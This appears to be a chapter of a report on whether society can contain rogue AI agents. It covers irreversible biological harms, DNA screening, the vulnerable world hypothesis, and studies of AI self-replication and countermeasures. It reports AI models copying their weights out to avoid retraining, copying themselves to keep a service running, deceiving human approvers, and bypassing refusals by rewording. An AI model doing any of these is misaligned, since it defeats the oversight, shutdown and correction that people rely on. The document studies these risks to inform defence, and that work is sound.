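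The defenses rely most on people for the worst harms and are most automatic for those that are easiest to repair. This is partly sensible. The Bank of England's Breeden doubted that people could check every action an agent takes, but they can realistically approve each of the very few that could start an epidemic or a war. However, people need accurate information to make good approval decisions, and an agent could deceive them.

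Preventing an irreversible action can depend on having time to check the information behind it, as the history of nuclear weapons illustrates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recounts that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that were likely to survive a surprise attack, especially those on submarines. Nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the standoff more stable. Earlier American war plans had leaned more toward striking first in a crisis. If a rogue agent planted a false warning of an attack, leaders who could safely wait would have time to check it, but leaders who expected to lose their weapons within minutes might not.

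### Why a release of mirror bacteria might be permanent

Biology is the clearest case of harm that can outlast its cause, because living things reproduce. The most extreme example is mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

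In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to make the bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious.

Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would barely respond. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might leave them alone. Mirror bacteria could then persist in the environment and keep exposing new victims.

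The group considered countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics and resistant crops. These might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them widely enough across the world's ecosystems to stop bacteria that were spreading and evolving. In the damage model, the harm would continue indefinitely and defenders could restore very little. Scientists could try to make the bacteria depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard.

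This warning is based on reasoning from known biology, since there is no mirror bacterium to test, and Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, which is weaker than saying such infections are likely. This still matters for the containment argument, because anyone who claims that society caps the damage has to rule out the worst case.

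In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments, but AI that speeds up research could shorten that time. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life is still strictly hypothetical, but that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might expect, even though experts broadly agree that nobody should make it. According to an article by Think Global Health, scientists' self-restraint isn't enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology existed. The best time to put barriers in place is therefore before it exists.

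### How hard is the laboratory work?

Ordinary pathogens are a more immediate danger than mirror bacteria. An AI agent trying to release one of these pathogens would need a person or a machine to do the physical work. Knowing the steps does not guarantee being able to carry them out, since much laboratory skill comes from practice.

The best evidence on this barrier comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, while the rest had only the internet.

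Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the AI group got further through almost every stage. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

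AI helps much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on written and computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The review also cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialties.

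*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials and shows a similar pattern, but the laboratory evidence is thin. Besides the trial with 153 people, it lists only two laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. The eight-person study found no evidence that AI helped, while the ten-person study's results tended to favor AI but were too limited by its size to be conclusive.

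In a newer test, the AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan a dangerous project on paper. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helped them. The test adds little evidence because it was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and nobody tested whether any plan would work. Laboratory trials should be more informative, and Reflection has begun them for more capable models.

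Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that argues the hands-on barrier is overrated and reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance is necessary, but the 2025 trial suggests that people can fail even with a capable adviser. The trial's models are now more than a year old, so its result is better evidence that the barrier existed in 2025 than that it still exists.

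### Robots, helpers and insiders

Instead of relying on beginners, an agent could use automated laboratories, which already do some of the work that people used to do by hand. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. Another system used AI and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. These machines reduce the need for skilled people, but someone has to own them, stock them and let the agent use them.

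Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed that it worked. Making a DNA sequence not found in nature is also far from making a dangerous organism, which would need to infect people, spread between them and survive outside the laboratory. Researchers may have good reasons not to attempt or publish such a study, so its absence is limited evidence about what AI could do.

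A rogue agent could also use human helpers, who could supply skills that novices lack, but any of them might become suspicious, refuse or call the police. The open-source maintainer who rejected a rogue agent's code in July 2026 provided this kind of check. The agent could weaken this barrier by deceiving helpers into believing they were doing ordinary research.

An AI agent's access probably matters more than the advice it can give. Chan and colleagues argue that insiders pose a distinct risk because they can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. An AI agent that already handles purchasing or runs equipment for a biology laboratory would resemble an insider. Its messages would come from a known customer, and its orders would look like part of the laboratory's normal work. Most of the trials measured how much AI helps a person without such access, so they could underestimate the danger from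 an agent that already has it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many projects need synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from a commercial supplier. Screening these orders is one of the few defenses that work before the harm starts. Suppliers can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical substance.

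For years, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, screen orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who violate the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

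The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it exempts private laboratories and companies that take no federal money. Two bills in Congress could extend the requirement to every supplier. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) said the rules apply only in the United States and do not cover the many DNA printers already in use. They also worried that the agency responsible for testing the screening systems might be underfunded. One of them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

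The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on similar rules, according to Hopkins (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal requirement to screen orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

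Screening also has to recognize dangerous sequences. Older systems mostly search for similarity to known ones, and AI can design proteins that look different but work in much the same way. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports a test of four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to deal with this. Two reliably caught the altered sequences, even in short fragments, and the other two improved after further upgrades. This is encouraging because defenders repaired a known weakness, but Horvitz still calls for new methods as AI design improves. Chan and colleagues report that in another test, every AI agent beat the typical expert on a set of tasks that included getting past screening, though this benchmark doesn't establish that suppliers would have filled the orders.

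*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these goals would still leave gaps. If each supplier had an independent 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, an agent that could keep trying would have a 65% chance of getting at least one order through in ten attempts. If the first refusal led to a report that stopped the agent, its chance would be only 10%. Much of screening's usefulness therefore depends on reporting, and the new American policy requires approved screening systems to send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

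### The vulnerable world hypothesis

These barriers matter because releasing an ordinary pathogen is still difficult. Bostrom asked what would happen if a discovery made mass destruction easy. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

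Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Nobody knew this until physicists did the research, so he thinks humanity was lucky. In the alternative history, keeping the easy method secret would have been nearly impossible, because a scientist who wanted colleagues to stop working on it would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret.

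Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from acting illegally, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade.

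The more harm an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If five people with moderate skills needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Only one group would need to succeed, and if 10,000 groups each had a one-in-10,000 chance in a given year, the chance of at least one success that year would be 63%.

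Rogue agents raise a similar worry. A developer that runs millions of instances adds many potential actors, and even a very rare persona shift could add to the apocalyptic residual. The comparison has limits, since the agents that went rogue in 2026 were trying to pass tests, not cause mass destruction. Instances of one model also share their weights, so they are more likely than millions of separate people to all stay out of the residual or all fall into it.

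Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A general defense would need much stronger global governance, and policing that could stop almost anyone before they acted, possibly through constant surveillance of everybody. He also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy their own machines. The new American policy is a milder version of that idea.

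### Is the world really that fragile?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, doubts the related claim that technology is steadily making small groups more dangerous. He had not seen data showing this trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that making policy for extreme cases will lead to bad policy. His argument is a strong objection to adopting mass surveillance because of a thought experiment, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself, because we can't learn much about a technology nobody has invented yet from data on ordinary attacks.

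Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, mostly wants to add to Bostrom's policies, but he questions two of the assumptions. He thinks an urn is a very crude model of invention because new technologies grow out of existing ones in ways people can study. Researchers could map which lines of work lead somewhere dangerous and avoid them. The warning about mirror bacteria is a good example, since scientists identified the danger before anyone could create the bacteria. A map would also help someone looking for dangerous technologies, so it would work best with controls on the materials.

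Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because totalitarian rule and ideology turn some people into would-be destroyers. If he is right, heavy surveillance could increase the number of people it was meant to stop. For AI agents, the size of the residual depends much more on how developers train and supervise them, which is a reason to keep improving alignment even if society's defenses also improve.

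### Many steps, and time to notice them

Defenders of the containment argument can accept that some harms are permanent and still argue that a single agent is very unlikely to cause the worst of them. Deleting a database takes seconds, but a biological catastrophe would probably require months of physical work, special materials and people who might ask questions. Every stage before the release would be a chance to detect the project before it caused any harm. The defenses would work as usual, but they would have to succeed before the release.

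Adamala and colleagues want to keep this true for mirror life. They recommend rules, including controls on key components, that would force anyone trying to create it through several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

Suppose that each month of work carries a 15% chance that somebody notices the project and stops it. A project that takes a year would escape notice only 14% of the time. If AI and laboratory robots reduced the work to three months, it would escape 61% of the time. The work could also fail for other reasons, so neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe. But speed alone could remove much of the protection that detection provides. Repeated attempts would weaken it too. With ten independent year-long projects, the chance that at least one escaped notice would be 78%.

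This reply is persuasive for the agents of 2026, most of which ran for hours or days on computers that someone else could turn off. It depends on an agent being unable to keep a project going for months, for instance by copying itself to other computers. It also depends on the agent not being capable enough to cut out most of the steps or hide their purpose from everyone involved.

The assumptions about access matter at least as much, because whoever grants an agent access decides how many steps it still has to complete. The many steps needed to cause irreversible harm protect society from an agent that starts with nothing. An agent already working in a laboratory with dangerous samples, or in a military command system during a crisis, could begin near the end of the process, and people would have far fewer chances to notice.

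## Does one rogue agent stay one?

Replication would invalidate the containment argument's first premise, that one agent has limited resources. If an agent starts a copy of itself on another computer, it gains that machine's computing power and any passwords and accounts on it. The copy can then make further copies, and defenders who find one still have to find the rest.

Replication also makes a rogue agent harder to shut down. In 2026, the testers had a simple remedy: they could turn off the computers on which the rogue agents ran. If an agent copied itself onto hijacked machines in a dozen countries, no single operator would control them all, so somebody would have to find and clean every machine. An agent can also recruit others that are already running, as some did in OpenAI's tests, but their owner can still turn them off.

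METR described the danger of rogue agents copying themselves in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's report defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Leading models could not then complete every step of copying themselves, so test results from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of the danger than a 2024 forecast.

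### What a copy needs

A working copy of an agent needs the model's weights, the software that lets the model use tools, a prompt that tells it what to do, and a computer powerful enough to run the model. An agent based on an open-weight model can download its own weights from the internet. An agent based on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, would have to steal its weights from the developer or use a different model.

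AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that separately test the steps an agent must complete to copy itself. The agent has to obtain weights and computing power, install the copy and keep it running. Buying computing power can involve passing a cloud company's identity checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups.

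The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 groups over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access to the computers.

RepliBench's tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That judgment covers models released up to October 2025, and the next generation did much better at the stages that had been hardest.

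### The first complete copies

Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research tested the whole process at once by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model there. The table covers five of the ten models they tested and leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
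| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 30 of 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 28 of 48 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models improved too, from no copies in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 copies in 36 runs with GPT-5.4. Both companies have since released stronger models.

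The Claude models mostly failed after breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the server every time but transferred the weights in only eight runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 runs, but only six of its copies responded when the researchers checked. The larger Qwen model passed the copying to a second agent, and in most runs where it controlled the server, that agent never started or could not find the model's files. The researchers attribute most of these late failures to agents running out of context or to slow transfers, not to a lack of ability. Better software around the model might fix many of them.

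In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next server and started another copy there. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Such chains are still fragile, because every step has to succeed. When the larger Qwen model attacked three different servers in turn, its success rates were 19%, 9% and 6%. At those rates, all three steps would succeed about once in 1,000 tries if each copy had only one attempt, though a real agent could usually try again.

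The test was easy in several ways. Each server had one simple flaw, no other defenses, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack and made sure it could run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to real replication, and they did not test that step.

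The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. The 81% result is therefore evidence that a skilled agent can install a model elsewhere, not that Claude can escape from Anthropic. This limits how far a persona shift could spread. If a closed model went rogue and installed Qwen, only the prompt would pass on the harmful aim, because Qwen has different weights, and Qwen might refuse to cooperate. The larger Qwen model refused in 62% of its runs against the first server, though rewording the request could get past refusals.

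### Whether agents would try

The researchers told the agents to replicate, so these tests measure ability. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but other experiments have produced attempts under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after its trainers had fed it documents saying they would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

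*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic work settings without telling them to replicate. Over half tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. This is probably closer to how accidental replication would start, with an agent making extra copies to finish its job. But an agent that copies itself within its employer's cluster has not escaped, and the employer can still delete the copies.

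Outside experts who commented on the Palisade results worried more about criminals than about agents acting on their own, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Criminal use may well come first, but society would face much the same problem either way, because a criminal who released copies on stolen computers might be unwilling or unable to recall them.

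METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those groups highly robust. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that under OpenAI's policy replication no longer affects whether a model can be released.

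### Scarce chips and cheap devices

The best models need expensive chips, which is a good reason to doubt that rogue copies would spread far. Most of these chips are in data centers, whose owners charge for their use and have an incentive to investigate unexplained activity. Few servers on the public internet have suitable chips. Moving a model also leaves traces because the files are large. The larger Qwen model, for example, takes up about 119 gigabytes. A cloud company that finds a rogue agent using its service can close the account, and governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

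This protection is strongest for the largest models. The smaller Qwen model needs only one data-center chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, and it left working copies more often than the larger one. The $150,000 that the bank failed to recover in the earlier hypothetical case would rent chips for about 9 to 17 copies for a year, and an agent that hijacked computers would pay nothing for them.

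Traces of copying are also easy to miss at companies that work with AI, where people move large models and start new ones every day. Air and colleagues found that agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not rely on one pattern to detect them.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to figures AISI published in 2025. If that gap holds, monitoring the most powerful chips delays the spread of a given ability but doesn't prevent it. The delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems.

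The hardware argument would be much weaker if small models could replicate on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic's experiments on this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the much larger open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyze the July attack, could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and so could stronger models. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

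Zhou and Freeman expect such copies to spread slowly, doubling in number over days. But nobody could shut them down from a central point, and unlike ordinary malware, they could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also say the experiments do not demonstrate self-replication, because the model in control ran on other hardware. These objections give good reason to distrust the date but less reason to dismiss the trend, since the same small models already manage many of the steps.

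For now, to run copies that could carry out an expert attack, a rogue agent needs hardware that somebody is likely to be watching. Copies that could hide in television boxes would be slow and less capable. Thousands of these weak copies could still send fraudulent messages or flood websites with traffic, but they would be less likely to breach a well-defended bank. As small models improve, the copies that can hide will become more capable.

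### When copies spread and when they die out

Whether copies spread depends on whether they multiply faster than defenders remove them. In an invented case, 100 copies are running and their number doubles every five days. At the end of each five-day period, defenders remove a fixed share. The number of copies then changes by this factor:

Growth per period = 2 × (1 − share removed)

| Share removed each period | Growth per period | Copies after 50 days | Copies after 100 days |
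|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 5,800 | 330,000 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 620 | 3,800 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 11 | 1 |

A rogue agent's copies die out if defenders remove more than half of them in the time the copies take to double, and they spread if defenders remove fewer than half.

Whether the damage has a limit also depends on the threshold. Suppose each copy causes $1,000 of damage per period. If defenders remove 60% of the copies each time, the expected total is $500,000, however long the last few copies survive. If they remove 51%, it is $5 million. If they remove 50% or less, the damage keeps growing until the copies run out of computers they can use. A small improvement in defense therefore prevents much more damage near the threshold than far from it.

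Slowing the copying helps as much as removing copies faster. If the copies double every five days, defenders who remove 10% of them each day remove 41% in that time, which is too few to stop the growth. If the copies took ten days to double, the same effort would remove 65% and the outbreak would die out. Repairing software and checking who rents computing power can slow the copying, even if defenders never catch a copy that way.

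Early action helps too, because a small outbreak can die out by luck. If each copy has an independent 40% chance of removal in every period, an outbreak that starts from one copy has a 44% chance of dying out, even though the average number of copies grows. If it starts from ten copies, the chance is about three in 10,000.

A single large cleanup is not enough. Removing 99% of 10,000 copies leaves 100, and if defenders then relax, those can grow back to 10,000 in about 33 days. A hidden copy also survived the worldwide shutdown in the exercise Krueger described.

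In practice, the share of copies that defenders remove would change over time. They would probably find the careless copies first, so the survivors would be harder to catch. But once defenders learned how the copies were getting in, one patch could block them on every computer that installed it. Patching works well against ordinary worms, which depend on particular flaws, but an AI agent might look for another way in.

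Timing is the most worrying part of the Palisade results. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If copies doubled every hour, defenders would have to remove half of them every hour to keep the number from growing. Growth that fast could not last, because the spread is limited by the number of vulnerable computers with the right chips, and an agent would soon run out of them. Small models raise that limit because they can run on more computers.

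### Emergency measures against a widespread AI

If copies did spread around the world, governments might consider measures that affect every computer at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and quickly. Each option could do immense harm, so the analysis assumes an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

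The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Each explosion's pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 weapons. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, perhaps especially in data centers, while power grids might suffer badly. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer finds that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centers would probably be better whenever defenders know where the AI is.

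A global internet shutdown could stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. The United States might try to disable the systems that direct traffic between networks, but it would need to control nearly all the main network companies, many of which are abroad. It has more influence over the internet's central address directory, since nine of the 12 organizations that run it are headquartered in US territory. But other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, and an AI could use numerical addresses without it. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Vermeer concludes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work. Even a successful one would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

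The third option is specialized AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. These tools seem more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet. The hunter/killer AI would have an advantage because it could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever computers it could find. But to keep up, the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well.

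Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so prevention and planning matter most. This conclusion applies to the worst case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as separating networks and turning off data centers, which work best before copies have spread widely, so defenders would not necessarily be helpless against a few hundred copies of a small model.

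### RAND's exercise on an attack by rogue agents

Local measures also depend on people recognizing what they are facing. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-hour RAND exercise that they ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, who included 17 current or former government officials and were otherwise mostly RAND analysts, played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

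In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for no known motive.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Because these responses conflicted, they considered it very important to trace an attack quickly, and they wanted a private channel to China set up in advance.

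Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They wanted experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for essential services, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They said the government was poorly equipped to shut down such machines and would need help from the companies that make and run them. Their ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

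The exercise is useful evidence of how officials might make decisions, but not of how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread. Its week of confusion is realistic, since Hugging Face also needed a week after ending the July intrusion to learn whose agents were responsible. A week's delay would leave defenders with about 2.6 times as many copies to remove if the copies doubled every five days, and 128 times as many if they doubled every day.

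Copies on stolen computers might take even longer to trace, since no developer would have records of what they were doing. Smith and colleagues report that participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was attacking, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Governments can prepare those steps now and could take them on the first day of an attack, before knowing who was behind it.

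## How reliable would the defenses have to be?

How reliable the defenses have to be depends on how many rogue agents there are. Containing 99.9% of them would be very good by most standards, but it might not be enough if there are many. Companies run the same models so often that even a very rare failure could happen every year.

Suppose that companies run AI agents N times a year. Each run has a chance p of going rogue, and society's defenses have a chance q of failing to contain a rogue run. A run counts as uncontained here if it does more than some chosen amount of damage, such as $1 billion. On average, there are then Npq uncontained cases a year. If the runs are independent, this gives approximately:

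Chance of at least one uncontained case in a year = 1 − exp(−Npq)

In an invented example, companies run agents ten billion times a year and one run in a million goes rogue, so there are 10,000 rogue runs a year.

| Chance that defenses fail against a rogue run (q) | Uncontained cases expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
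| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Defenses that contained 99.9% of these agents would let about ten through each year. To keep the annual risk near 1%, the defenses could fail against only about one agent in a million. Even then, the risk over ten years would be nearly 10%.

Ten billion runs a year is a reasonable assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that language models process billions of queries a day, although one agent's run can include many queries. The rate of one in a million is harder to judge. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower than the one break-in per 23,500 runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but it isn't clear how much lower.

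The risk depends only on the product of the three numbers, so making agents go rogue a tenth as often reduces it as much as making the defenses fail a tenth as often. If the number of runs doubled every year, developers and defenders would together have to halve pq every year to keep the risk constant.

Nobody could confirm a q of one in a million from experience. If defenders contained 10,000 rogue runs in a row, they could be 95% confident only that q was below about one in 3,300. If q were that high, an uncontained case the next year would still be 95% likely. Confirming a q of one in a million would take about three million rogue runs without a failure, or 300 years in this example.

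### Estimating rare behavior before release

Developers can estimate p somewhat better. Jones and colleagues sent a model the same query many times and measured how often it gave a harmful answer. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of getting one. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest chances, and the highest chances in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows. The researchers could therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

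When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast other behavior, including power-seeking actions. But they tested the method on at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the original sample. To forecast ten billion runs at that ratio, a developer would need a test of ten million runs that resemble real use. The method also measures only the model's behavior, so it can't help estimate q.

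### What the formula leaves out

Most rogue runs would probably attempt nothing serious. If one in 1,000 of the 10,000 rogue runs tried to cause a disaster, there would be ten attempts a year, and a q of one in 1,000 would keep the annual risk near 1%. Defenses therefore need to be extremely reliable against common kinds of attack but can be less reliable against rare ones.

Rogue agents also vary in capability. Suppose that 9,900 of them are clumsy and always fail, while the other 100 are experts that each have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The average q is 1 in 10,000, so there is about one uncontained case a year. The defenses would look perfect in a test that used only clumsy agents.

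The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but instances of one model may go rogue together, and defenses may share a weakness. Suppose that a shared flaw lets 100 rogue agents through in one year out of every 1,000, and none get through in other years. The average is 0.1 agents a year, for which the formula gives a 9.5% annual risk of at least one getting through. The real risk is 0.1%, but defenders would have to deal with 100 uncontained agents at once.

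Finally, q changes as defenders learn. After an agent gets through, they usually block the method it used, so the number of serious cases may depend more on how many methods exist than on how many agents try them. But defenders have to understand a failure to learn from it, and OpenAI's staff did not understand what had failed after their June 2026 alert. Learning also comes too late if the first failure starts a pandemic.

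### One loss can outweigh thousands of others

The formula counts the uncontained cases without showing how large they are. Losses have a heavy tail if very large ones, though rare, are common enough to make up much of the total. Statisticians often describe such losses with the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss:

Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an exponent of 2, losses above $2 million are 25% as common as losses above $1 million. With an exponent of 0.7, they are 62% as common. The table compares the two exponents when the smallest loss is $10,000.

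| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $14,000 | $27,000 |
| Largest of 100 losses (median) | $120,000 | $12 million |
| Largest of 10,000 losses (median) | $1.2 million | $8.7 billion |
| Average share of the total due to the largest of 10,000 | Under 1% | A little under half |

The median losses are similar, but the largest of 10,000 losses is about 7,000 times larger with the lower exponent. With an exponent of 0.7, someone who had seen 100 incidents, the worst costing $12 million, should expect the worst of 10,000 incidents to cost roughly 700 times as much.

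*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that the distribution has no finite average if the exponent is 1 or less. The average of the losses so far may look stable for years and then jump when a much larger loss occurs. The amount of money in the world limits real losses, but that limit is enormous, and a record of small incidents doesn't show where a lower one might be.

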